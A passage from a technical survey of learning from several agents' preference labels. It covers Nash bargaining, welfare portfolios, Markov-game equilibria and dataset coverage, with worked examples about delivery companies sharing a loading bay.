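Zhong and colleagues describe Nash bargaining as an alternative to their main rule. It fixes the zero point by subtracting Vₘ⁰, the value each agent m would get if there were no agreement. Among policies that give every agent a gain, it chooses the one that maximises the product of the gains, Vₘ(π) − Vₘ⁰. Adding a constant to an agent's values leaves its gains unchanged, and rescaling each agent's values separately does not affect which policy has the largest product. The gains are differences in returns, so the developer can estimate them from ordinary comparisons, provided some comparisons include trajectories from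 the no-agreement policy.

Somebody still has to choose the baseline policy. If it picks A, B and C equally often, the agents' starting values are 2.67, 2.67 and 4.33. No single trajectory gives all three agents a gain, but a mixture of 90% B and 10% C does, and it gives the largest product of their gains. If the baseline is instead an existing robot's policy of always doing A, agents 1 and 2 already have their favourite, so no new policy can give them a gain, and agent 3 cannot improve its position. Using the existing policy as the baseline therefore assumes that it is fair enough to build on.

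The developer could instead use switching the robot off as the baseline. Suppose that gives agents 1 and 2 a return of 0 and agent 3, who depends on the robot, a return of −10. The gains then equal the numbers in the shifted table, and the rule chooses A if the policy has to be deterministic. Agent 3 has the weakest bargaining position because it would suffer most without a deal. Its weak position may be a good predictor of how a negotiation would end, but it seems a poor reason to give a dependent resident less.

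Another possible zero point is each agent's worst available outcome. Park and colleagues mention a version of Nash bargaining that subtracts this minimum. In the running example the gains are (3, 3, 0) for A, (2, 2, 4) for B and (0, 0, 9) for C, so B wins. If the data also included a trajectory E in which the robot breaks agent 3's belongings, with returns of 1, 1 and −10, agent 3's gains from A, B and C would each rise by 10. The rule would then pick A instead of B, although nobody would choose E. The result therefore depends on how bad the worst trajectory in the data is for each agent.

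The pessimistic objective of Park and colleagues subtracts the value of a reference policy after combining the agents' rewards. Because the subtraction comes after the combination, it removes a constant that all agents share but cannot correct the zero point of one agent.

The developer can set the unit by rescaling every agent's returns to run from 0 to 1. The totals are then 2 for A, 1.78 for B and 1 for C. This assumes that the difference between the best and worst trajectory matters equally to everyone, so a resident with a mild preference about noise counts as much as one who can't sleep because of it. Leaving the Bradley-Terry estimates as they are avoids that assumption but requires everyone's labels to be equally noisy. Kim and colleagues assume only that all rewards lie between the same two positive limits. This doesn't settle the unit, because an agent's rewards need not span the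 whole range.

A developer could include in the comparisons one outcome that should matter equally to everyone, such as an hour without electricity, and scale the returns so that this outcome lowers each agent's return by the same amount. But an outage would matter more to a resident who uses a breathing machine. Any such scale depends on a judgement about people's circumstances that the developer cannot check using the labels.

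### Offering several policies

If the people responsible cannot agree on a welfare function, the developer can show them the consequences of several. Kim and colleagues compute a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal policy for every p-mean. In an α-approximate portfolio, the best policy for each p achieves at least α times the highest possible welfare.

If the choice in the running example is limited to the three trajectories, B alone is enough for α = 0.9. B is optimal for all p below 0.81, and at p = 1 its total of 10 is 91% of C's. People who disagree about p might therefore accept B.

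The algorithm starts with a very low p, computes the best policy for it, and searches for the highest p up to which it can confirm that this policy is good enough. It then computes a new policy at that point and repeats the search until it reaches p = 1. Because a p-mean never decreases as p rises, checking the two ends of an interval can be enough to confirm that a policy is good enough for every p in between. The number of policies is at most on the order of ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible reward.

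One of the three tests used data from an Indian health programme that sends automated messages to mothers. Health workers can telephone only some of the mothers each week, and different policies favour different age and education groups. Two policies were enough to reach 98% of the best welfare for every p tested, compared with 55% for two policies chosen at random. No portfolio in the three tests had more than ten policies. The full method can require a lot of computation. In a simulation of disaster relief, it solved the optimisation problem 43 times to find four policies that reached 99.8%, while a simpler method solved it four times and reached 92%. The full method can also miss its target when the learning algorithm is imperfect. In a taxi simulation, eight policies reached 87% instead of the intended 90%.

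These percentages also depend on the zero point. If the developer adds 1,000 to every return in the running example, each of the three trajectories reaches at least 99% of the best welfare for every p. A portfolio containing only A would then pass the test, even though A gives agent 3 its worst available outcome.

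## Choosing a joint policy when the labelling agents also act

A welfare function may be enough to choose a policy for a household robot, because the robot carries out whatever policy the developer installs. But the delivery companies can retrain their own vehicles, so the developer also has to consider what each company would gain by departing from the plan.

### Markov games and the Nash gap

The usual model for this situation is a Markov game, which *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes as the multi-agent version of the standard model of a single learner in an environment. It consists of:

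- a set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- a set of actions for each player, with all players choosing at the same time;
- probabilities for the next state, which depend on the current state and everyone's actions;
- a reward for each player, which also depends on the state and everyone's actions;
- a number of steps, H, after which the episode ends.

Player i's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. The joint policy π is the list of all the players' policies, and π₋ᵢ is the same list without player i's. If Vᵢ(π) is player i's expected return, the Nash gap is

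Gap(π) = Σᵢ [ max Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ],

where the maximum runs over all policies πᵢ′ that player i could switch to. No term is negative, because a player can always keep its current policy. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium when the gap is zero.

Unlike the welfare functions, this target doesn't require the developer to decide whether one player's gain is worth more than another's loss. Each term in the gap compares one player's returns only with that player's other returns, so adding 10 to all of agent 3's returns doesn't change the gap. Doubling them doubles agent 3's term, but a term of zero stays at zero, so the equilibria stay the same.

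### A prisoner's dilemma

Ignoring those comparisons can lead to an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Suppose two delivery companies share a loading bay. Each can cooperate by keeping to its booked slots, or defect by turning up early and blocking the bay. The table gives company 1's return first.

| | Company 2 cooperates | Company 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
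| Company 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other company does. The Nash gap is therefore 2 when both companies cooperate, 1 when only one does, and 0 when both defect, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The developer gets little warning of this from the labels if it compares only the two symmetrical outcomes. Each company prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection by 2 units, and so labels it as better 88.1% of the time. The most likely label vector is (+1, +1), which appears in 78% of comparisons. Mutual cooperation also ranks first under the welfare functions, since it has the highest sum, product and minimum, and it is the Condorcet winner of the pooled labels.

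The data show the temptation to defect only if they include a trajectory in which one company defects alone. When the companies compare mutual cooperation with a trajectory in which only company 1 blocks the bay, company 1 prefers the blocking trajectory 73.1% of the time, while company 2 prefers cooperation 95.3% of the time. The next section covers which comparisons a dataset needs to show this temptation.

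A central designer can ignore the temptation if it controls every vehicle and the companies cannot override it. The companies are then in the position of the three residents, and both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. The designer can also ignore the temptation when all players have the same returns. Any deviation that helped one player would then help all of them, so a policy with the highest total return is already an equilibrium. Even under central control, a company can usually still leave the scheme, so the designer should check what each company would get on its own.

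If the companies keep control of their vehicles, the developer can only recommend mutual cooperation, and each company has a reason to ignore the recommendation. Mutual defection is still not a sensible training target, because both companies have told the developer that they would rather avoid it. This equilibrium is better read as a forecast of what will happen unless somebody changes the game.

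### Signals, commitments and the choice of equilibrium

One possible change is to let the players coordinate through a shared signal. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution p that everyone knows and tells each player its part. No player can gain on average by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator while the others obey:

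E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed action aᵢ′,

where uᵢ is player i's return and the mediator draws a from p. In a game with several steps, the same condition applies to policies instead of single actions.

Such a signal can greatly increase the agents' returns. Suppose two vehicles meet at a junction. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both wait, they get nothing, and if both go, they crash and get −10 each. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each goes with probability 4/15, which gives each an expected return of 0.27 and causes a crash 7% of the time. If a traffic light instead shows green to one vehicle and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green, each has an expected return of 2.5, and neither gains by running the red light.

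A signal from the mediator does not help at the loading bay. Company 1 can always defect and gain 1 each time the mediator tells it to cooperate. The only coarse correlated equilibrium is again mutual defection.

Nika and colleagues adopt coarse correlated equilibria mainly because they are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general Markov games, where the players' interests may only partly conflict. Their method works backwards from the last step and simulates repeated play at each stage with an algorithm called Optimistic Hedge. In each round, every simulated player shifts probability towards the actions that would have done well against the others so far, with extra weight on the latest round. The average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. After T₂ rounds with n players, stopping early contributes a term of order Hn²/T₂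 to the error bound, so doubling the number of rounds halves that term. To use the result, the companies need a common source of random signals. They must also commit to following their instructions before seeing them, because a coarse correlated equilibrium may include instructions that a player would rather disobey after seeing them.

Commitments change the returns. At the loading bay, a penalty worth more than 1 unit for each defection would make cooperation better for each company, whatever the other did. The developer would have to work out how much money 1 unit represents, because the labels do not show this.

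The prospect of future dealings can deter defection, as a penalty does. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. Defecting gains 1 today and loses 2 on every later day. If the companies meet again the next day with probability δ, the expected loss is 2δ / (1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least one third. This works only if the policies can depend on past behaviour. It also fails if the companies know which day is the last. Both will defect on that day, so they have nothing to lose by defecting the day before, and so on back to the start. Zhang and colleagues and Nika and colleagues study Markov games with a known end.

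Other games have several equilibria, and the developer has to choose one. If blocking the bay while the other company cooperates were worth 2 instead of 4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria. Both have a Nash gap of zero, so an algorithm that only minimises the gap could return either. In that case the choice is easy because both companies prefer cooperation. At the junction, one equilibrium always favours vehicle 1 and another always favours vehicle 2, so the developer must again compare one player's gain with another's loss.

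*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) describes how the selection problem arises even among agents with a common goal. Its agents first explore together to reduce their uncertainty about the environment. An arbitrary equilibrium would not be adequate for this, according to the paper, because some equilibria collect less information than other joint actions. Once the agents have built a model of the environment, the method can compute an equilibrium for any later set of preferences without new samples. A developer with such a model could compute several equilibria and show them to the players, but a developer with only a fixed file of labels can't send agents out to explore.

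All these definitions also assume that players care only about their expected returns. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* drops this assumption for people. It models them with prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more than equal gains and overweight small probabilities, and studies whether their play against expected-utility maximisers settles into an equilibrium. A company's manager may have a reason to deviate from a joint policy even when the company's computer does not.

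### The training pipeline of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues set out to learn a Nash equilibrium from label vectors. Their theoretical algorithm estimates the Nash gap cautiously. For every player, it takes an optimistic estimate of the best deviation and subtracts a pessimistic estimate of the player's current value. It then picks the joint policy with the smallest total. This requires a search over all joint policies, which is not practical, so their experiments use a different procedure:

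1. Fit a reward model for the agents to the label vectors.
2. Train an imitation model, π_b, to predict how likely each joint action is in the data.
3. Train a joint policy on the fitted rewards, with a penalty for actions that the imitation model considers unlikely.

The reward model minimises the sum of the agents' negative log-likelihoods from the first section plus a smoothing penalty:

(α / Var(r)) × average of Σₕ ‖r(sₕ, aₕ) − r(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁)‖².

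The sum runs over neighbouring time steps. Before scaling, a return of 10 spread evenly over ten steps has a penalty of zero, while the same return placed on the last step has a penalty of 100. Dividing by the variance of the predicted rewards keeps the penalty in proportion as the rewards grow or shrink.

Smoothing is meant to make the rewards easier to learn from and to prevent shortcuts. Expert teams often begin an episode with the same recognisable moves, so a reward model can predict the labels by rewarding those moves and ignoring what the team achieves later. The smoothing penalty makes it harder to put all the reward on a few steps.

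The policy then maximises the expected value of

Σₕ [ r_std(sₕ, aₕ) + β log π_b(sₕ, aₕ) ],

where r_std is the sum of the agents' standardised rewards, which brings in the assumption about units from the previous section. The second term discourages actions for which the data say little about the reward. With β = 1, a joint action that makes up half of the data in some state costs 0.7, and one that makes up 1% costs 4.6. Zhang and colleagues cap the cost at 10 per step.

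### Splitting the team's value between agents

A table of values for every joint action grows too fast to be practical, since five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a value decomposition network, which writes the team's value as a sum with one term for each agent:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ).

Each agent can then maximise its own term without searching through the others' actions.

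The loading bay fits this form exactly. The companies' returns total 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so each company's term is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting raises company 1's own return by 1 but lowers company 2's by 3. Company 1's term includes both effects, so the trained vehicles would cooperate.

The team's totals at the junction cannot be written as a sum of one term per vehicle. They are −20 if both vehicles go, 5 if only one goes and 0 if both wait. If all four cases are equally common, the closest such sum gives −12.5, −2.5 and 7.5 respectively. Both vehicles therefore wait, although the team would do better if only one went.

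### An equilibrium in theory, a sum in practice

In the loading bay example, the theoretical algorithm aims for mutual defection, while a policy that maximises the sum of the two returns cooperates. Zhang and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this difference because the trained agents were always on the same side. The agents cover landmarks without colliding in Spread, guide each other to targets in Reference, and prepare dishes together in Overcooked. The fourth task, Tag, normally sets predators against a prey, but Zhang and colleagues gave the prey a fixed policy and trained only the three predators. They also measured the agents' returns but not the Nash gap. The results are evidence that the pipeline can train teams, but they do not show whether it finds equilibria between rivals.

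The reward model, as the paper describes it, computes each agent's reward from the state and that agent's own action. In a one-step game, such a model cannot represent how company 2's action affects company 1. Suppose all pairs of outcomes at the loading bay are equally common. When company 1 cooperates in one trajectory and defects in the other, only 36% of its labels favour the one in which it cooperates. Its fitted reward is then about 0.58 higher for defecting, and the sum of the two companies' rewards favours mutual defection. Mutual defection is also the equilibrium, but the sum favours it only because the model leaves out the harm to the other company. The restriction matters less in longer games, because the next state, for example a blocked bay, often reveals what the other agents did.

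### What the two penalties contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested each penalty by removing it. The table shows average returns over ten runs, with higher numbers better.

| Task | Both penalties | No smoothing | No penalty for leaving the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −20.8 | −22.2 | −22.6 |
| Reference | −18.9 | −21.9 | −19.7 |
| Tag | 28.9 | 30.8 | 4.1 |
| Overcooked | 238.9 | 240.0 | 0.0 |

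Smoothing helped in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked. In Tag, predators earn a reward only at the moment of a catch, so a smooth reward fits the task poorly. The Overcooked result is weak evidence either way because Zhang and colleagues used a smoothing coefficient of 0.001 there, compared with 1 in the other tasks.

The smoothing strength that best fit the labels was also much lower than the one they used. In the other three tasks, a coefficient of 0.001 fit slightly better than no smoothing, while a coefficient of 1 fit worse. Policies in Spread and Reference still improved at 1, so a developer who chose the coefficient by its fit to the labels would miss this improvement. It probably occurs because an algorithm can learn more easily from a slightly less accurate reward that arrives at every step.

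The penalty for departing from the behaviour in the data mattered in every task, and without it the Overcooked agents never scored. Raising β to 10 or 100 almost never reduced performance, so Zhang and colleagues recommend a value in that range. But because the penalty is capped, a β of 100 applies it in full to every joint action whose estimated probability is below about 90%. This strongly pushes the policy to copy the most common behaviour wherever one action dominates the data. The ablation doesn't include a run with only this penalty, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance came from the learned rewards.

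The method also did less well in larger teams. In Spread with four agents, it scored −31.1 per agent on one of the datasets, compared with −50.8 for agents that moved at random. With seven agents, it scored −25.5, which was worse than the −23.6 for random movement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the general difficulty of training many agents at once.

### MAGPIE: a teacher for each agent

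MAGPIE, a system by Mu and colleagues, also learns a reward for every agent and adds the rewards up, but it collects labels during training and uses a different kind of judgement. The separate teachers mentioned in the first section compare short segments. Mu and colleagues use separate teachers because, they argue, a person judging a whole team at once will make mistakes, especially when its members have different jobs. Judging which member contributed more is no easier if one agent can only send messages and another can only move.

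Every 500 training iterations, the system shows each teacher 300 pairs of recent segments, refits that agent's reward model, and recalculates the rewards of stored experience. It trains the policy with QMIX, an algorithm that allows the team's value to be any increasing function of the agents' values, not just their sum.

The experiments covered three small cooperative tasks and a simulated phone factory. In the factory, three agents run circuit-board mounting, assembly and testing, and choose between three speeds. The team's reward is 0.5 for each finished phone, minus 1 for each item that overflows a buffer and a small penalty for energy use. Over five runs per task, MAGPIE's learning curves ended close to those of QMIX trained on the true rewards, though slightly lower in Spread. MAGPIE also stayed close to QMIX in Spread with three to six agents. The extra reward models added little training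 time. MAGPIE took 15.44 hours to train in Spread, compared with 15.38 for QMIX.

MAGPIE also did better than two methods that learn from one label for the whole team. This comparison is less convincing because Mu and colleagues gave the team a random label whenever the teachers disagreed, to imitate an overloaded judge. If three teachers' labels were unrelated, three quarters of the team labels would be random. A majority vote over the same labels would have been a stronger baseline.

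### Does maximising the sum give an equilibrium?

Mu and colleagues prove that a joint policy which maximises the sum of perfectly learned rewards is a Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on Assumption 7, which requires that when an agent makes a change its teacher prefers, the other agents together lose less than that agent gains. At the loading bay, the sum is highest when both companies cooperate, yet either company can gain 1 by defecting. The theorem doesn't apply to this game because company 1 gains 1 by blocking the bay while company 2 loses 3, which violates the assumption.

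The theorem also uses a narrower idea of equilibrium than the companies would care about. Mu and colleagues assume a single global reward, and the theorem proves only that no agent can increase that reward by changing its own policy alone. They also assume that each teacher prefers a change exactly when it increases the global reward. This is reasonable for a team with a shared goal, but it means that the teachers never have to weigh an agent's interests against the team's.

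The theorem would still not apply to the dilemma if we replaced the sum with another increasing aggregate F. Company 1 prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation, so the assumption about teachers requires F(4, 0) > F(3, 3). If Company 1 defects, Company 2 prefers to defect too, so the assumption also requires F(1, 1) > F(4, 0). Together these inequalities imply F(1, 1) > F(3, 3), which is impossible if F is increasing.

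This also exposes a gap in the argument of Mu and colleagues, who present an increasing aggregate as sufficient to align the teachers' preferences with the global reward. The sum is increasing, but it falls from 6 to 4 when company 1 makes a change that it prefers. Their proof includes the deviating agent's gain but not the other agents' losses, which is why the theorem also needs Assumption 7.

The paper's second procedure would reach the opposite result. It changes one agent's policy at a time and keeps the change if that agent's teacher prefers the new behaviour. If both companies start out cooperating and each teacher judges by their own company's returns, company 1 switches to defecting, company 2 follows, and the procedure stops. Mu and colleagues present this as a conceptual argument, since it would need a teacher's judgement on every possible policy. The procedure agrees with the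 practical method only if the assumptions rule out conflicts like this one.

In practice, MAGPIE adds a small penalty to the fit when a teacher prefers a segment with a lower estimated team return. At the loading bay, the program could reduce this penalty by underestimating company 2's loss, which would hide the conflict without resolving it. Removing the penalty in Spread made training only slightly less stable. Mu and colleagues explain that their teachers already take the team's goal into account, so such conflicts are rare.

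A further theorem covers rewards learned from limited data. If every agent's reward is accurate to within e at each step, up to a shared scale and offset, then no agent can gain more than 2ne / (1 − γ) by deviating, where n is the number of agents and γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. With three agents and the paper's γ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a gain of up to 6. The guarantee becomes exact with unlimited data, but may be too loose to be informative for a dataset of ordinary size.

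### O-MAPL: one label for the whole team

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, take the assumption of a common goal to its conclusion and use a single label for each pair of trajectories. All agents share one reward, and the method does not fit a separate model of it. Instead it learns Q(s, a), the long-run value of a joint action, and V(s), the value of a state. The two determine the reward:

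r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the program fit Q directly to the labels. Each agent then learns to imitate actions from the data, with more weight on joint actions whose value is high for their state.

Bui and colleagues tested this method on battles in the video game StarCraft II and on simulated robots with several controllers. With labels based on the quality of the data, it won more often than a method with a separate reward model on all 19 battle tasks. On one task, it won 74.4% of battles, compared with 63.5% for the other method. Its advantage was smaller over a version that combined the agents' values more simply, and that version did slightly better on two tasks.

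A team label suits a project in which only the total matters. A developer who already has label vectors would first have to merge them, which raises the difficulties described in the third section and loses the information needed to find an equilibrium. Suppose that when one company blocks the loading bay, the returns are 2 and 2 instead of 4 and 0. The total is still 4, so a judge who looks only at totals gives the same labels as before. But mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium, because a company that defects from it drops from 3 to 2. Bui and colleagues note that their work focuses on cooperation and settings with some competition are harder.

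### Who supplied the labels

None of the three experimental studies used human labellers.

| Study | Labels for each pair | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One for each agent | Simulated from the true returns with Bradley-Terry noise |
| Mu and colleagues | One for each agent | Hand-written rules for each agent's role |
| Bui and colleagues | One for the team | The quality of the dataset each trajectory came from, or the language model GPT-4o |

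Bui and colleagues say that no human-labelled preference datasets exist for multi-agent learning. For the StarCraft tasks, they had GPT-4o label trajectories using details such as the units' health and positions. Training on these labels gave a higher win rate than training on the quality-based labels in 18 of the 19 tasks, usually by a few percentage points. The quality-based rule always ranks a trajectory from a better dataset higher, even if the team played badly in that trajectory, which may explain part of the difference.

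The hand-written rules in the phone factory show why the question a teacher answers matters. The assembly agent's teacher marks it down for overflows at its own station and at the next one, the testing station. A teacher who counted only the assembly station's overflows could prefer to push unfinished work down the line, much as a delivery company prefers to block the bay. The labels would have the same format, but the joint policy that maximizes the sum of the learned rewards might no longer be an equilibrium.

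## Collecting comparisons that identify an equilibrium

A developer training a single learner to drive considerately may need only recordings of considerate driving, because a pessimistic method has no reason to depart from the behaviour they show. Pessimism is not enough in a game, because each delivery company decides for itself whether to deviate. A company that gains from blocking the loading bay will do so whether or not the developer has a recording of it.

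### Two games with the same labels

Zhang and colleagues prove this with two small games, described here as two companies competing for the same orders. Each company delivers either in the morning or in the evening. If both choose the same time, they split the orders equally. In game 1 customers prefer mornings, so a company that delivers alone in the morning gets every order. In game 2 customers prefer evenings. The table gives company 1's share, and company 2 gets the rest.

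| Company 1 | Company 2 | Share in game 1 | Share in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Morning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Morning | Evening | 1 | 0 |
| Evening | Morning | 0 | 1 |
| Evening | Evening | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The only equilibrium of game 1 is for both companies to deliver in the morning, and the only equilibrium of game 2 is for both to deliver in the evening.

If the dataset contains just these two outcomes, it includes the equilibrium of whichever game the companies are playing. But each company gets 0.5 from each outcome in both games, so every label is random and each of the four possible label vectors appears a quarter of the time in either game. The labels therefore can't identify which game the companies are playing, however many comparisons are collected.

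Let p and q be the probabilities that companies 1 and 2 deliver in the morning. In game 1, company 1's expected share is (1 + p − q) / 2. It could gain (1 − p) / 2 by always choosing the morning, and company 2 could gain (1 − q) / 2. In game 2 the possible gains are p / 2 and q / 2. The Nash gaps are therefore

Gap₁ = 1 − (p + q) / 2 and Gap₂ = (p + q) / 2.

The gaps in the two games add up to 1 for every joint policy, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Sending both companies out in the morning gives a gap of 0 if the developer guesses the game correctly and 1 otherwise. Tossing a coin for each company gives a gap of 0.5 in both games. A shared signal doesn't help, because the gaps depend only on how often each company delivers in the morning.

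A comparison in which only one company deviates solves the problem. The companies can compare the outcome in which both deliver in the morning with the one in which company 2 alone switches to the evening. The switch raises company 1's share from 0.5 to 1 in game 1 and lowers it to 0 in game 2, so company 1 prefers the second outcome 62.2% of the time in game 1 and 37.8% of the time in game 2. If both companies label each pair, about 22 comparisons are enough to pick the right game 95% of the time.

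Cui and Du (2022) had already shown in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that a single missing outcome can cause failure, even when the data contain exact rewards instead of labels. Their example also has two games with four outcomes each. The data include three of the outcomes, and the fourth is a deviation from the equilibrium in both games. Any policy an algorithm returns has a gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games.

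### Three kinds of coverage

To say how much a dataset reveals about a policy, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d known features. Let ψ(τ) be the list of a trajectory's features at every step. The following matrix measures how well the comparisons cover the rewards:

Σʳ = λI + Σ (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′)) (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all compared pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that makes the matrix invertible. If many pairs differ in some combination of features v, the matrix is large in that direction, and the remaining uncertainty, √(vᵀ(Σʳ)⁻¹v), is small.

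In the delivery example, each of the four outcomes can have its own feature. With λ = 1, uncertainty about the difference between "both morning" and "both evening" then falls towards zero as the labels accumulate, but uncertainty about the difference between "both morning" and "company 2 switches" starts at 1.41 and never falls below 1.22.

A second matrix measures how well the data cover the transitions (the probabilities of the next state). It sums ψψᵀ over individual steps, where ψ is a step's features, instead of using feature differences between trajectories. The developer needs both matrices because the recordings show transitions directly, while the labels only give information about differences in total reward. For example, if the vehicles leave the same depot in the same way at the start of every recording, the developer learns a lot about what happens next but nothing about the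 reward for leaving, because that reward cancels out of every comparison. Nika and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning needs only transition coverage, since its data include the rewards.

Let U(π) be the uncertainty about rewards plus the uncertainty about transitions, added over the steps of an episode and averaged over the trajectories that π produces. If π* is a Nash equilibrium, the three kinds of coverage are:

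- Single-policy coverage, measured by U(π*).
- Unilateral coverage, measured by the largest value of U(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) over all players i and all policies πᵢ.
- Uniform coverage, measured by the largest value of U(π) over all joint policies.

Smaller values mean better coverage. The three requirements differ greatly in how many joint actions the data must cover. Suppose five players each choose once among ten actions, and the equilibrium involves no randomising. Single-policy coverage then requires data on one joint action, unilateral coverage on 46, and uniform coverage on all 100,000.

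In longer episodes, a deviation can lead to states that the equilibrium never visits, such as a blocked bay, and the data must also cover what happens when the other players follow their equilibrium policies there. The developer does not need separate data for randomised deviations. Cui and Du prove that a dataset covering every deterministic deviation also covers the randomised ones, because a randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones.

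The definition of U needs correcting because it includes, for every policy, uncertainty about the zero point of an agent's returns, which comparisons don't determine. In the delivery example with λ = 1, U(π*) never falls below 0.71, even though the dataset contains the equilibrium. This part of the uncertainty doesn't affect the Nash gap, which depends only on differences in returns. Nika and colleagues avoid the problem by stating their reward condition in terms of differences between trajectories.

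### Why unilateral coverage is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage allows an algorithm to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. The algorithm is the one from the previous section that minimises a cautious estimate of the Nash gap. The proof has three steps:

1. With high probability, the estimated gap of every joint policy is at least as large as its true gap.
2. The algorithm returns the policy with the smallest estimated gap, so that gap is no larger than the estimated gap of the equilibrium π*.
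3. The true gap of π* is zero, so its estimated gap consists entirely of estimation error, and that error concerns only π* and deviations from it by one player.

Other joint policies can remain poorly understood. Their estimated gaps will then be large, and the algorithm will avoid them. In symbols, with n players,

Gap(π̂) ≤ 4n × max E[ C_P × (transition uncertainty) + C_r × (reward uncertainty) ],

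where the maximum runs over single-player deviations from π*, and the expectation is over the resulting trajectories. Apart from logarithmic factors, C_P grows like dH and C_r like √(dH), where H is the number of steps. The published bound leaves out the factor n, although the proof adds up one error term for each player. The zero-point problem affects this bound too, so the reward uncertainty should be measured relative to a reference trajectory.

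The method adapts *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022), which assumed that the data contain rewards. Cui and Du estimate the value of a whole joint policy directly instead of adding up separate error margins for every joint action. The amount of data needed then grows with the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product. For five players with ten actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is 100,000.

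However, the computation remains intractable. Even with two players, two actions each, ten states and ten steps, there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic joint policies to search. Collecting more labels would make the estimated gaps more accurate but would not shorten the search.

Unilateral coverage is defined relative to an equilibrium that is still unknown when the data are collected. A developer therefore can't check the condition in advance, but can check whether the data cover deviations from a candidate policy.

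According to Cui and Du, no weaker coverage condition works for every two-player zero-sum game, but a particular game may be easier. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) studies two policies that compete for preferences. It proves a bound that depends on the opponent that best balances being well covered by the data with being close to the strongest reply, rather than on the worst-covered opponent.

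### What happens when the mix of recordings changes

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by building datasets from four kinds of play. In expert play, every agent had finished training. In unilateral play, one less-trained agent, or rookie, joined a team of experts. The other two kinds used only rookies or only agents that moved at random. Each dataset contained 960 trajectories in Overcooked or 38,400 in the other tasks, and ten times as many pairs as trajectories. The simulated labels contained little noise, with an agent preferring a trajectory whose return was one standard deviation higher about 99.3% of the time.

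The table gives the average returns after training with the pipeline from the previous section.

| Dataset | Expert : unilateral : rookie : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

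The mix made almost no difference in Spread. In Tag, where the predators need precise movements, a larger share of expert play mattered more than diversity.

The jump from 35.3 to 221.8 in Overcooked is the best evidence for unilateral data. A different learning algorithm, adapted from the single-agent method BCQ, showed a similar jump, from 50.3 to 215.0. But the runs varied a lot. With Mix-Expert data, the standard deviation in Overcooked was 55, larger than the average return.

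In Reference, by contrast, all of the improvement came from adding random play and none from adding unilateral play. Two expert teams earn similar returns, so comparing them gives little information about what makes play good. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward model stopped giving useful signals when they trained it on expert play alone. Its squared error was 2.33, while the average squared difference between two unrelated quantities on the same standardised scale would be 2. A single learner would need some bad examples for the same reason, so the result probably has little to do with equilibria.

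The experiments therefore support collecting varied recordings, but they do not test the theorem, because the trained agents shared a goal and nobody measured the Nash gap. In Overcooked, the Pure-Expert dataset consists of 960 recordings of skilled teams, so a program that copied them should have scored well. The return of 3.4 suggests that the training method failed, not that the data lacked a good joint policy to copy.

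The unilateral recordings also show the wrong kind of deviation for a competitive game, because a rookie who plays badly reveals little about how much a skilled company could gain by cheating. A more direct test would train policies for a game like the loading bay, with and without recordings of one company blocking it alone, and compare their Nash gaps.

### Choosing the next pair to label

If the developer can still request labels, they should next ask a question whose answer could change the estimated equilibrium. Most recent work on choosing comparisons concerns one labeller or one reward function, and some of its methods fail when several players act.

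*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that asks for feedback only on the actions about which it is most uncertain. In the delivery example, an uncertain label doesn't always make a comparison useful. If the developer thinks both games equally likely, the predicted label is 50–50 when the companies compare "both morning" with "both evening", and also when company 1 compares "both morning" with "company 2 switches". Only the second comparison helps tell the games apart, because the predicted probability is 62.2% under one game and 37.8% under the other, while for the first comparison it is 50% under both.

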